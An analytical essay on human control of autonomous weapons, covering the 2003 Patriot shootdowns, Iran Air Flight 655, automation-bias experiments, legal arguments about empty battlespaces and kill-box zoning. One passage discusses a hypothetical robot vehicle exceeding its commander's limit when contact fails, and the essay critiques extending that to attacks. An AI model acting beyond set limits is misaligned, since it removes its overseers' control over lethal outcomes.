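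Similar technology can leave people with more or less to do. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare the Navy's use of Aegis with the Army's use of Patriot, and find that the Navy tended to rely on people while the Army tended to rely on the system. They attribute this to differences in training, doctrine and procedures. Relying on people has its own dangers, since people under stress also make mistakes, and an Aegis cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988.

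### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews' job was to shoot down ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the missile defence a substantial success. The crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. But Patriots also shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three airmen.

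The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shooting. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It carried an IFF (identification friend or foe) transponder, which answers a coded radio signal to show that an aircraft is friendly. Ground crew had checked the transponder before the flight and found it working. By this point, unknown to the aircrew, it was not working, most likely because its power supply had failed.

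A Patriot crew picked up the Tornado while watching for ballistic missiles. Patriot's software identifies hostile missiles partly by how they fly. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on missile types from around the world instead of the threat from Iraq, so they were broad enough for a descending jet to meet them. The crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. Their equipment sent the encrypted IFF signal and received no answer. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but this battery had not loaded it.

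The crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a friendly aircraft was returning. Their instructors had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired within their rules of engagement and killed both men in the Tornado.

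The board of inquiry named eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the training, the missing codes, the faulty transponder and the battery's "autonomous" operation. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working without its headquarters, not that software fired by itself. US Central Command blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed procedure, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Both statements are compatible with the British findings, but a transponder will sometimes fail in any large air campaign, and the other seven factors explain why this failure was fatal.

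The board believed that if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This finding matters most for the question of control because waiting would probably have been enough to save the aircraft. But waiting could have killed the crew if the symbol had been right, and their training discouraged it.

After this shooting, Hawley writes, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before anything fired, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk when Patriot batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their command centre, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. There was no missile, and Hawley traces the false track to electromagnetic interference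 with the radar.

The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so readiness was the only remaining condition for firing, and the first available launcher fired. An interceptor of this type switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. Hawley believes the seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to White's jet instead.

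Central Command's published summary, as quoted by NBC News, gives a different account. According to the summary, the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests that they meant to fire. If the summary is right, people approved an attack on a missile that did not exist. Reports from more than one battery may have made them too confident that it was real, since the same interference could have affected more than one radar. If Hawley is right, nobody approved the attack, because the safeguard that commanders had added after the Tornado shooting gave an ordinary order a second meaning. Hawley better explains how the launch happened, but he was not in the command centre and is reconstructing what another man intended.

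An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight, and thinks the launch crew never knew for certain that they had hit the F/A-18. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command eventually decided against any disciplinary action.

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, then barred their crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. That restored human approval in the strictest sense, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain permission, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the Army never found out what harm the restriction would have done.

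### Why trusting the machine seemed reasonable

The Defense Science Board counted nine missile engagements against about 41,000 coalition flights. If each of N friendly flights has a probability f of setting off a false alarm, and the system detects all M real missiles, then on average the share of alarms that are false is roughly

Nf / (Nf + M)

Two shootings in 41,000 flights give a low error rate, f ≈ 0.00005, or one error in about 20,000 flights. But because there were only nine real missiles, 2 / (2 + 9), or 18 per cent, of engagements were against friendly aircraft. Had Iraq fired 900 missiles, the same two errors would have made up about 0.2 per cent of engagements. The calculation is rough, since the second shooting began with interference and not with a misread aircraft, but it supports the board's diagnosis. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, and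 the crews were using them with few missiles and many friendly aircraft in the sky.

The rarity of fatal errors also helps to explain the crews' trust. About 60 Patriot fire units served in the war and there were two fatal errors, so most crews could trust the machine throughout without ever firing on friendly forces. Major General Michael Vane asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep people alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is that nobody can count on people staying alert. They monitor automated systems badly, especially when little happens for long periods, and they need time to understand the situation when they have to step in. He had warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper.

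The Pentagon required "positive human control" over systems like Patriot but never clearly defined it. Hawley found that developers and users considered the requirement met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He still favours automation against a large missile attack, where operators checking every shot would be too slow. He asks for crews who know that the system makes mistakes and who have practised on hard cases instead of drills.

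Others focus on earlier decisions by the people who built and bought the system. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Patriot shootings to a disconnect between the Army's users and its software contractors, and ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. That slightly overstates the case, since loading the missing codes and teaching crews to wait didn't require rewriting any software. But an operator cannot narrow overly broad missile criteria during a one-minute emergency, and Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode gave people few opportunities to influence an engagement short of stopping it.

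### Testing people who supervise machines

Kahn and colleagues explain that automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A person may fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or may follow a warning that is wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the second kind of error, but an inquiry cannot show how often other crews would have done the same. To measure that, researchers need experiments in which they know the right answer and can vary the machine's advice.

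Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest such experiment on a military task, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Some then received advice, described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's described competence also made a difference.

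This is good evidence that a short introduction to AI could make an operator worse at supervising it, which should concern any army that plans to give its officers only a few hours of training. It is weaker evidence about how often real crews would accept a wrong recommendation, because the participants were members of the public who were not under fire and had no commander to answer to. The study also predates the current generation of AI. Better systems could change the results in either direction, because they might make fewer mistakes but also leave people less willing to look for them.

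Showing people the reasons for a machine's output can help. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin trained a deliberately flawed image classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. They showed its results to 27 students who had studied machine learning, and ten trusted it. After the students saw which parts of each picture the classifier had relied on, only three did. The sample was small and the students were under no time pressure, but the improvement was large, and a label such as "missile" leaves out the kind of information that produced it.

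Rare errors are hard to study in experiments of this sort. Suppose a targeting aid makes one serious mistake in 500 recommendations and an operator spends 30 seconds on each. She will see a mistake about once every four hours, so a researcher would need more than 80 hours to watch her handle 20. The practical solution is to plant mistakes more often, but a participant who has caught two errors in the first ten minutes will be much more suspicious than a soldier who has seen none for a month. Laboratory results may therefore make supervision look better than it is. A convincing study of people overseeing several drones would use trained operators, long shifts and very few planted errors, and compare their results with those of the software alone.

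More time does not by itself prevent automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Although nobody there had to decide within a minute, the Post Office preferred to believe that hundreds of its branch managers were thieves rather than that the software was wrong.

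### Can control move up to the commander?

The political theorist Elke Schwarz thinks that better training and interfaces will not solve the problem. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, she rejects the idea that a weapon is a passive tool that acts only on its user's instructions. AI sorts the world into categories and probabilities, presents a short list of targets and sets the pace at which the operator works through them. Under time pressure, people fall back on quick, automatic reasoning, playing down doubt and ignoring missing evidence. She adopts an account on which a person is morally responsible for a killing only if she sees herself as a moral agent, knows enough to foresee the outcome and reaches the decision through her own reasoning. Schwarz thinks that AI targeting weakens all of these conditions while leaving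 the person formally in charge.

Much of Schwarz's argument fits the Patriot crews, who saw what the system's categories allowed them to see, but it is too strong as a claim about every AI-supported weapon. An officer who has a day to examine a proposed strike on a bridge can look at older photographs, ask an analyst who has not seen the software's recommendation, and turn the strike down. The recommendation will influence her, but so would a colonel's. The argument is stronger when officers have less time and fewer other sources of information, so armies can use it to identify which uses of AI to worry about most.

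Hepworth and colleagues, writing mainly from Australian universities, start from the same difficulty but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that when jamming can cut the link and the enemy acts faster than a person can, control over each action is often impossible, and insisting on it gives up the advantages of autonomy. They would replace it with "meaningful human command", in which machines receive orders as subordinates do under mission command. In mission command, which many Western armies already practise, a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates work out how to achieve it.

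Their example is an imaginary robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks a partly hidden route, puts concealment before speed, and tells the vehicle to notify him with a recommendation if leaving the planned route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a 7 per cent detour. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when he learns of it, and the soldier arrives alive.

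The story shows why a commander might want a machine that can interpret an order sensibly, but it leaves out the hard case. The vehicle was on a rescue, its limit was a number, and exceeding that limit added only a few minutes. In an attack, the order might be to destroy a rocket launcher unless the harm to civilians would be excessive, and software cannot measure excessive harm the way it measures journey time. If the drone loses contact and judges that the commander would have accepted a few more deaths, his later approval will not undo them. Aegis's doctrine statements also express a commander's wishes in advance, but as limits on speed, height and direction that she can check. "Meaningful human command" would have the machine interpret her wishes as well as carry them out. It could work for attacks if the machine treated the limits as absolute and broke off when it could not reach the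 commander. But an enemy could then stop the attack by jamming communications, which is the weakness that Hepworth and colleagues set out to remove.

### Are people worth keeping in the loop?

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller doubts the underlying assumption that human control is worth having. In a 2023 article, *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he lists biases that affect soldiers, such as overconfidence, stereotyping and noticing only what confirms a first impression. He is pessimistic about training people out of them and concludes that, when it comes to obeying the law of war, "humans are the problem, not the solution." He also objects to critics who would ban autonomous weapons on principle, because they would have to keep the ban even if such weapons killed fewer civilians.

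In their reply, Schwarz and Renic say that Heller is attacking a view that hardly anyone holds. Critics of autonomous weapons know that soldiers are often cruel or careless. They argue that the law of war was made for people, who can understand what killing means and take responsibility for it. Heller answers part of this by noting that soldiers already fire at places without knowing who is there, and that whoever programs a weapon chooses the kinds of target it will attack. Schwarz and Renic accept that such precedents exist, but argue that choosing a kind of target in advance is different from judging a particular person at the moment of the attack.

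Schwarz and Renic are more convincing when they examine Heller's evidence. He compares real soldiers, with all their faults, to machines as their makers describe them. One of his figures for machine vision, an accuracy of 94.78 per cent, comes from a company's own material. Another, "nearly 95%" for recognising weapons, comes from a promotional video for a scanner meant for shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure is much evidence of how a machine would perform on a battlefield, where people hide and smoke blocks the view. Schwarz and Renic also cite an account of AI-supported targeting in which operators can approve 80 targets an hour. That allows 45 seconds for each target, still more than the reported 20-second checks in Gaza.

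Heller is right that a human's presence is not evidence of restraint, and Schwarz and Renic, on the other side of the debate, credit him with pointing out that putting humans on the loop does not solve every problem. But the 80 approvals an hour only partly support his case. If people approve whatever the machine proposes, removing them would change little, as Heller might say, though it would not make the attacks more lawful either. His case needs a comparison of the civilian deaths caused by autonomous weapons and by soldiers in the same kind of fighting, which neither he nor his critics have. Without it, an objection in principle is harder to dismiss than Heller suggests, because the deaths a ban would supposedly cause are still hypothetical.

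Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, has more reason than most to doubt human judgement. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a battle in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. His platoon had been fighting for 20 hours and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

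Ramos had time, full authority and several sources, so this appeared to be a real decision. The sources may have been less independent than they seemed, since a tired sniper who has heard that the enemy is near is more likely to take a moving figure for an enemy. Ramos thinks that software which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, which no software could do. That matters to the wounded men and to the army, but he could do it only after the shots had been fired.

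He still wants people to decide whether to kill in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he argues that telling these apart takes an understanding of people that computers lack. This is plausible, but his own mistake was a failure of human understanding, so it does not support the argument. He would allow autonomous weapons in "low-clutter environments", such as high altitude, open ocean and structured airspace. Yet the Tornado was in structured airspace, flying at the published speed and height for returning to its base, when the Patriot hit it.

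### When approval is a decision

An approval is a decision if the person could have refused for a reason the machine had not supplied, and if her refusal would have stopped the attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have refused to fire, but they had almost nothing to base a refusal on. With a good link to headquarters, they could have used the same minute to ask whether any aircraft were due back. An officer who spends an hour studying only the software's output is in a worse position than a crew with one minute and that link, although her records would look far more thorough.

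Approval rates alone do not show whether an officer is checking the software's work. An officer who accepts all 500 of its recommendations may be inattentive, or may be checking carefully and finding that the software is right. An army can find out which by planting false targets in exercises, such as a school bus that the software labels as a troop carrier, and counting how many the officer rejects. Trials of the Patriot missile system show that such tests can be revealing. Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in later trials of its software, particularly when events departed from the script.

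If officers catch nearly all of the planted errors while working at the pace and level of fatigue of real operations, their approval is worth waiting for. If they miss most of them, the weapon is effectively autonomous and their approval only slows it down, so the army should use it only where it would be willing to let it fire unsupervised.

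## Fighting at sea, in the air and in space, where few civilians live

An armed force that wants to let a weapon fire without human supervision can look for a place where there is nobody to hit by mistake. The open sea, the sky and orbit are usually suggested, and the law of war gives the idea some support.

### The legal argument from empty places

In 2012 the campaign organisation Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, partly because it believed they could not tell soldiers from civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) replied in *Out of the Loop* that such a weapon could still be lawful. Both taught international law at the US Naval War College but were giving their own views.

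Their argument depends on the difference between a weapon that is unlawful in itself and a lawful weapon that someone uses unlawfully. A rifle is lawful, but shooting a prisoner with it is a crime. They consider a weapon indiscriminate in itself only if, given its intended use, an attacker could never use it without putting civilians at excessive risk. They give the example of the Scud, an inaccurate missile that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq could lawfully have fired Scuds at troops in open desert. Firing them at cities was unlawful, even though the cities contained military targets, because the missiles could not reliably hit those targets.

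An autonomous weapon that cannot tell civilians from military targets may therefore be lawful where there are no civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher mention an attack on a tank formation in a remote desert, and the use of such weapons from warships "in areas of the high seas far from maritime navigation routes". They add that the weapon must be unable to reach places where civilians are, either because it lacks the range or because its users have programmed a boundary. They think it arguably needs a time limit too, since few areas are always empty of civilians.

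The argument works, but it shows only that a weapon is not unlawful in itself. One realistic lawful use is enough to show that, even if most other uses would be crimes. The absence of civilians is also not enough to make the use in the desert example lawful, because the law protects wounded and surrendering tank crews too.

### Why the sea suits machines

Sparrow and Lucas (2016), in *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, make a better case for fighting with machines at sea. Robert Sparrow is a philosopher and a founding member of a group that campaigns for limits on armed robots, and George Lucas is a retired professor of the US Naval Academy. They disagree about much, but both expect that if robots can ever tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, it will be on and under the sea. There are fewer objects to confuse there, and radar and sonar distinguish warships from civilian vessels better than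 sensors on land distinguish fighters from villagers.

Incoming missiles are even easier to recognise, because they can fly at 300 metres per second only a few metres above the waves, which no fishing boat or airliner does. A Phalanx gun set to fire only at objects that fast and low is very unlikely to mistake a civilian craft for a target, although bullets that miss the missile could still hit a boat beyond it.

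Of these settings, deep water has the fewest civilians. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy introduced in 1979. It was a torpedo in a capsule anchored to the ocean floor, with a sonar that detected submarines and ignored surface ships. When it picked up a hostile submarine, it would release the torpedo without human approval. CNAS considers the risk of a mistaken attack extremely low, because friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were and "there were no civilian objects in the undersea operating domain".

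Civilian submersibles work around oil rigs and cables, as Sparrow and Lucas point out, so that last statement is too sweeping. Their presence hardly matters for a mine that detects Soviet submarines by sound, because those submarines sound nothing like a small inspection craft. It would matter much more for a weapon that targets small uncrewed submarines, which may sound very similar to the ones that inspect pipelines.

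CAPTOR had caused no known civilian casualties when Sparrow and Lucas wrote, nor any significant international protest. This is evidence for the separation claim, since nobody was in or on the loop. But the Navy never fought the war it designed the mine for, so the record mostly shows that CAPTOR could lie in wait safely. Sparrow and Lucas also doubt that people would be as relaxed about its successors. CAPTOR stays in one place and threatens only submarines, whereas navies are now developing armed uncrewed craft that can roam, some of which may attack surface ships.

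### Merchant ships, fishing boats and people in the water

A warship is easier for a weapon to recognise than a guerrilla fighter, but it may be harder to keep away from civilians. Sparrow and Lucas explain that the sea has few visible boundaries and that trade continues in wartime, so merchant ships and ferries sail through the same waters as navies.

Warships also mix with civilian ships for a military reason, because navies often fight over trade. In 1987, for example, American warships were in the Persian Gulf to escort tankers. An undiscriminating weapon could lawfully be used in the patch of ocean Schmitt and Thurnher describe, far from any shipping route, but there may well be no enemy there.

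Even a weapon launched at an enemy in open water may have to search for it. According to CNAS, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s flew to where its target was supposed to be. If it found nothing there, it searched the area that the ship could have reached since launch. For a ship with top speed v and a delay of t, that area is at most

A = π(vt)²

A ship that can do 30 knots may be up to 15 nautical miles away after half an hour, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the circle covers about 2,800, four times as much. A captain who has checked the water around the enemy ship has therefore checked very little of the area the missile might search. The US Navy never used this missile in combat and has since retired it, so there is no record of how well it would have avoided merchant ships.

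Sparrow and Lucas identify four kinds of ship that would be hard for an autonomous weapon to judge: neutral warships, ships that have surrendered, ships too badly damaged to fight, and merchant ships. A neutral frigate may be the same class as an enemy one, and a sinking destroyer may be unable to signal surrender. In both cases the weapon could identify the type of ship correctly and still attack when doing so is unlawful, or at least wrong. One remedy would be to let the weapon attack only ships that are firing, but this would make it much less useful for closing off an area or striking first.

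Merchant ships are hard to classify because their status depends on what they are doing. A ship carrying enemy troops can be a lawful target, while the same ship carrying grain usually is not. A crewed warship can stop the ship and send people to look in the hold, but an uncrewed boat probably cannot.

In late November 2025, Ukrainian sea drones hit two merchant tankers, the Kairos and the Virat, in the Black Sea off Turkey. Both had civilian crews, who survived. Ukraine's security service published video from the drones' cameras, which is consistent with operators steering them but does not rule out software guiding the last stretch. The attacks show that tankers are now among the targets of uncrewed weapons. They are not evidence of machines misidentifying targets, because the drones apparently hit the ships that Ukraine meant to hit.

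Ukraine justified attacking the tankers on the grounds that they served the Russian oil trade, which pays for the war. Schmitt and Thurnher note that the US Navy's legal handbook counts objects that sustain a war effort, such as oil exports, as military objectives, but that this position is controversial among lawyers. A better sensor would not resolve the disagreement, because somebody still has to decide whether the target profile should include oil tankers.

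Small boats raise the opposite problem, since their status is clear but they are hard to identify. International rules require identification transponders mainly on larger ships, so many fishing boats do not carry them, and a rubber dinghy full of migrants almost certainly will not. On radar, the dinghy and a drone boat packed with explosives both appear as small, low, unidentified objects. Speed helps to tell them apart, because an overloaded dinghy is slow. But a fishing skiff with a good outboard motor may be fast, and its crew may head straight for a warship because they need help.

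Seafarers must rescue people in danger at sea, including enemy sailors after a battle, when they can do so without serious risk to their own ship and crew. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that an uncrewed ship might have a stronger duty than a crewed one, since going to help would endanger nobody aboard. It could at least drop a life raft and a locator beacon. But the duty applies only to vessels able to rescue people, so nobody expects it of a cruise missile. A navy could therefore escape much of the duty by buying boats that cannot help. This matters more to survivors in emptier seas, where no other ship may come.

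Autonomous weapons might also drive civilians out of waters they have a right to use. International law prohibits drifting mines that do not disarm themselves within an hour, even though any given ship is unlikely to hit a given mine. Sparrow and Lucas think that free-roaming armed submersibles might deserve similar treatment. If shipowners keep their vessels in port for fear of such weapons, trade suffers even if the weapons never make a mistake. If a military then described the water as empty, that would be because its own weapons had kept civilians away.

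### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the southern Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the data the ship recorded with what its crew remembered.

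The Vincennes was an Aegis cruiser, but people were in the loop throughout. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire, his superior agreed, and a crewman pressed the button that authorised the launch.

Air corridors covered more than half of the Gulf. Bandar Abbas was both a civilian airport and a military airfield from which Iran had been flying F-14 fighters. The airliner was inside a corridor 20 miles wide, three or four miles from the centre line, and was running 27 minutes late. The previous September, the United States had warned pilots that they might be at risk if they flew near its ships in a threatening manner or did not answer requests to identify themselves. Few airlines changed their routes, so civilians continued to fly through the area.

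Soon after take-off, a crewman on Vincennes read a military identification code that Iranian F-14s were known to use. The ship's recordings show that the airliner sent only a different code. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it possible that the crewman's equipment was still set to the distance of the airfield and picked up the code from another aircraft there. After that reading, most of the team believed they were watching an F-14. One man jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. On a nearby frigate, USS Sides, the captain judged that the same aircraft was no threat and turned his attention to another.

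The most puzzling mistake was about height. When the airliner was 15 nautical miles away, Vincennes's system showed it at 11,000 feet and climbing, but one controller remembered 7,700. When the ship fired, the system recorded 12,950 feet, but another man remembered 7,800. A crewman repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, and the officer advising Rogers on air defence passed this on without checking the screen in front of him. Navy medical specialists attributed such errors to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort evidence to fit what they expect.

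They had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the holiday weekend. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds from first hearing of the aircraft to deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun.

The American armed forces were investigating themselves, without the airliner's flight recorders, so their conclusion that no American was culpable deserves some scepticism, as does the chairman's opinion that Iran bore the main responsibility. The technical findings are more credible because they contradict the crew's account and count against the Navy.

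CNAS blames the disaster on overloaded commanders and suggests that more autonomy in combining and processing data might have prevented it. US Department of Defense investigators lend this view some support. They found that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. He would then not have acted on the false reports about the aircraft's descent and identification code.

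But much of what worried Rogers was true. The aircraft had taken off from a military airfield during a battle, was heading towards his ship and had not answered his warnings. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, and the Navy had never claimed that it could. Whether Aegis would have spared the airliner in an automatic mode depends on the rule the crew had given it. When the missiles struck, Flight 655 was flying at 383 knots (about 197 metres per second) at a height of about 4,100 metres. Aegis would have ignored it under a rule to shoot down fast missiles just above the waves, but might well have destroyed it under a rule to shoot down attacking aircraft, which were what the crew feared, even if every reading had been correct.

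So the disaster supports the narrow claim about missiles much better than the broad claim about the sky. It also weakens the idea that a human in the loop is enough to make shared airspace safe. Schmitt and Thurnher cite it to make that point, along with a 1994 case in which American pilots looked at two US Army helicopters from close range over northern Iraq and still shot them down. In both cases the people firing had to work out who else was in the area, and neither case shows that a machine would have done better.

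### Cables and satellites

Almost nobody lives on the seabed or in orbit, but people elsewhere depend on both, so an attack there can harm civilians hundreds or thousands of miles away.

In February 2024 a Houthi missile hit the cargo ship Rubymar in the Red Sea. The crew abandoned ship with the anchor down, and the Rubymar drifted for days before it sank. Three underwater data cables broke in the same period, and American officials thought the dragging anchor had probably cut them. If they were right, a missile fired at a ship cut communications that people on several continents were using, although nobody had aimed at the cables. In that case, a perfectly accurate autonomous weapon could have caused the same damage, because the cables were cut by the ship's anchor as it drifted after the strike.

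The effects can last longer in orbit. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own disused satellites with a missile. The debris included more than 1,500 pieces large enough to track from the ground, and the seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian, took shelter in their docked spacecraft. Much smaller pieces are dangerous too. The energy of a fragment with mass m and speed v relative to whatever it hits is

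E = ½mv²

An attacker who destroys a satellite has very little control over where the pieces go. They may hit a weather or communications satellite belonging to a country that has no part in the war. A 10-gram fragment that hits a satellite at 10 kilometres per second carries 500,000 joules of kinetic energy, about as much as a 1.3-tonne car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour.

The legal argument from empty places does not cover debris from destroyed satellites well, because it is about whether a weapon can find the right target. Schmitt and Thurnher describe a separate rule against weapons whose effects nobody can control, however accurately they strike. Their examples are a contagious disease and malware likely to spread from a military network to a civilian one. They do not discuss orbit, and states have not generally accepted that the rule forbids destroying satellites. But debris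 resembles their examples because it keeps travelling after the attack and can hit civilian property as well as military property.

Jamming a satellite or blinding its camera leaves no debris, so a fight in orbit could in principle stay more contained. But soldiers and civilians often use the same satellites. Ships' crews and ambulance drivers, for example, navigate by satellites that also guide bombs. Fighting in an empty place protects civilians much less when they depend on the objects there.

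### Weapons that leave the places they were built for

Schmitt and Thurnher show that some autonomous weapons could have lawful uses. Governments sometimes also need assurance that a weapon they approve for the open sea will not be used in a busy strait or a city. The law forbids using it there if it would endanger civilians indiscriminately, but cannot physically prevent such use. Iraq, for example, repeatedly fired Scud missiles towards cities, although they could be used lawfully in the desert.

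A weapon can also be moved from sea to land for good reasons. In the 2000s the US Army put Phalanx guns on trailers and took them to Baghdad to shoot down rockets and mortar shells. Bullets that miss at sea usually fall into the water, but in Baghdad they would have fallen on the city, so the Army used ammunition that destroys itself in the air. Both the guns and the change of ammunition probably saved lives. But decades of safe firing over water could not have shown whether Phalanx was safe to use above a city, and its naval record was of little use until the Army changed the ammunition.

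There is also some evidence that armed forces don't always use whatever they can build. After the Gulf War, the Pentagon developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that would search an area for missile launchers and attack them by itself. It passed its tests, but CNAS reports that the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of attacking the wrong thing was too high, particularly in longer or wider searches. However, later leaders could reverse that decision, and the United States was not losing a war when the Pentagon made it.

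It therefore makes a large difference whether a weapon's limits are physical or set in software. CAPTOR's capsule could not follow a submarine into a harbour, because the Navy had anchored it to the ocean floor. An armed submersible with enough fuel to cross an ocean may have only a software boundary to keep it out of a shipping lane. A commander can move that boundary in minutes, and will be most tempted to do so when the enemy shelters among merchant ships.

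## Zones on a map in which machines may attack on their own

On land, a commander can rarely count on finding a place with nobody in it. But he may find one that is empty for a few hours, and could mark it on a map and let drones attack on their own only there. Armies have marked off areas in this way for decades, mostly to keep their own forces from hitting one another.

### Kill boxes, no-fire areas and minefields

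A kill box is a mapped area of ground and the airspace above it. A commander opens one so that forces can attack targets inside it with less coordination than usual. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) traces the idea to South Korea and West Germany in the late 1970s. In the 1991 Gulf War, each box was about 30 nautical miles long (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, *Kill Box Update*, 2008). For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US planners divided each box into nine squares, each 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometres) across, which is still big enough to hold a large town.

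Suppose a pilot finds a column of tanks in an open kill box. Normally she would have to ask whether friendly artillery was about to fire through her flight path. In a "blue" kill box she doesn't need to ask, because only aircraft may attack there. In a "purple" one, artillery may fire too, but usually the shells have to stay below a set height and the aircraft above it. In both, she still has to work out whether the tanks are the enemy's and who is near them. US joint doctrine, which FlyAndWire's *Kill Boxes Part I* (2025) quotes for players of flight simulators, classes the kill box as a "permissive" measure. This only means that headquarters don't have to coordinate each attack with one another, and every duty under the law of war still applies.

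Kill boxes have been harder to keep track of than to draw. According to FlyAndWire's *Kill Boxes Part III* (2025), an established kill box stays open until someone closes or cancels it. The officers who wrote the first joint manual in 2004 assumed that the armed forces' planning software would soon handle kill boxes, and as Fillman and DeFore recount, nobody noticed until 2020 that it couldn't. By then, two editions of the manual had given instructions that units could not carry out on their computers. A test in 2021 produced a workable format but confirmed that staff still have to track open boxes by hand. Early in a large war, the orders that show the boxes may change up to 12 times a day.

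US forces may not fire into a no-fire area, or let the effects of their fire reach it, unless the headquarters that set it up agrees or they have to defend themselves against an enemy inside it. A commander might draw one around a hospital or a refugee camp.

A mine also attacks without anyone's approval, and a minefield is probably the oldest kind of zone for weapons that do this. A 1907 treaty on naval mines requires states to notify shipping of the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. Rules that states agreed in 1996 require an army that lays long-lasting anti-personnel mines to mark, fence and watch the area, to warn civilians and keep them out. A commander who sets up a kill box tells only the forces doing the shooting, and usually has good reasons to keep it secret from everyone else, including the people whom the weapons might kill.

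### Carey's proposal

Michael Carey, the president of the American Society for AI, wants these maps to also mark where machines may attack on their own. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), he argues that jamming, lack of time and overloaded operators in Ukraine have left the requirement for human approval of every attack "effectively dead". Commanders remain responsible for what their forces do, so he looks for decisions they can still make slowly and with good information.

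One such decision is the choice of a "program", Carey's term for the types of target a weapon may attack, the rules it follows and how much it may do alone. The captain of an Aegis warship already makes this choice when she sets the ship's rules for firing. But a ship moves slowly and mostly defends itself, while an attack drone may fly over a village, a friendly platoon and an empty stretch of enemy ground in one flight. A program cautious enough for the village would leave most of the drone's autonomy unused over the empty ground, and jamming may prevent anyone from changing the program during the flight.

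Carey proposes changing a drone's program according to its location on a map. Testers first certify how reliably each type of drone can carry out each program. They might rate one model as good enough to attack armoured vehicles without supervision. Staff officers then divide the operating area into cells and classify each by risk. A cell with no civilians or friendly forces counts as low-risk, but one with a hospital does not.

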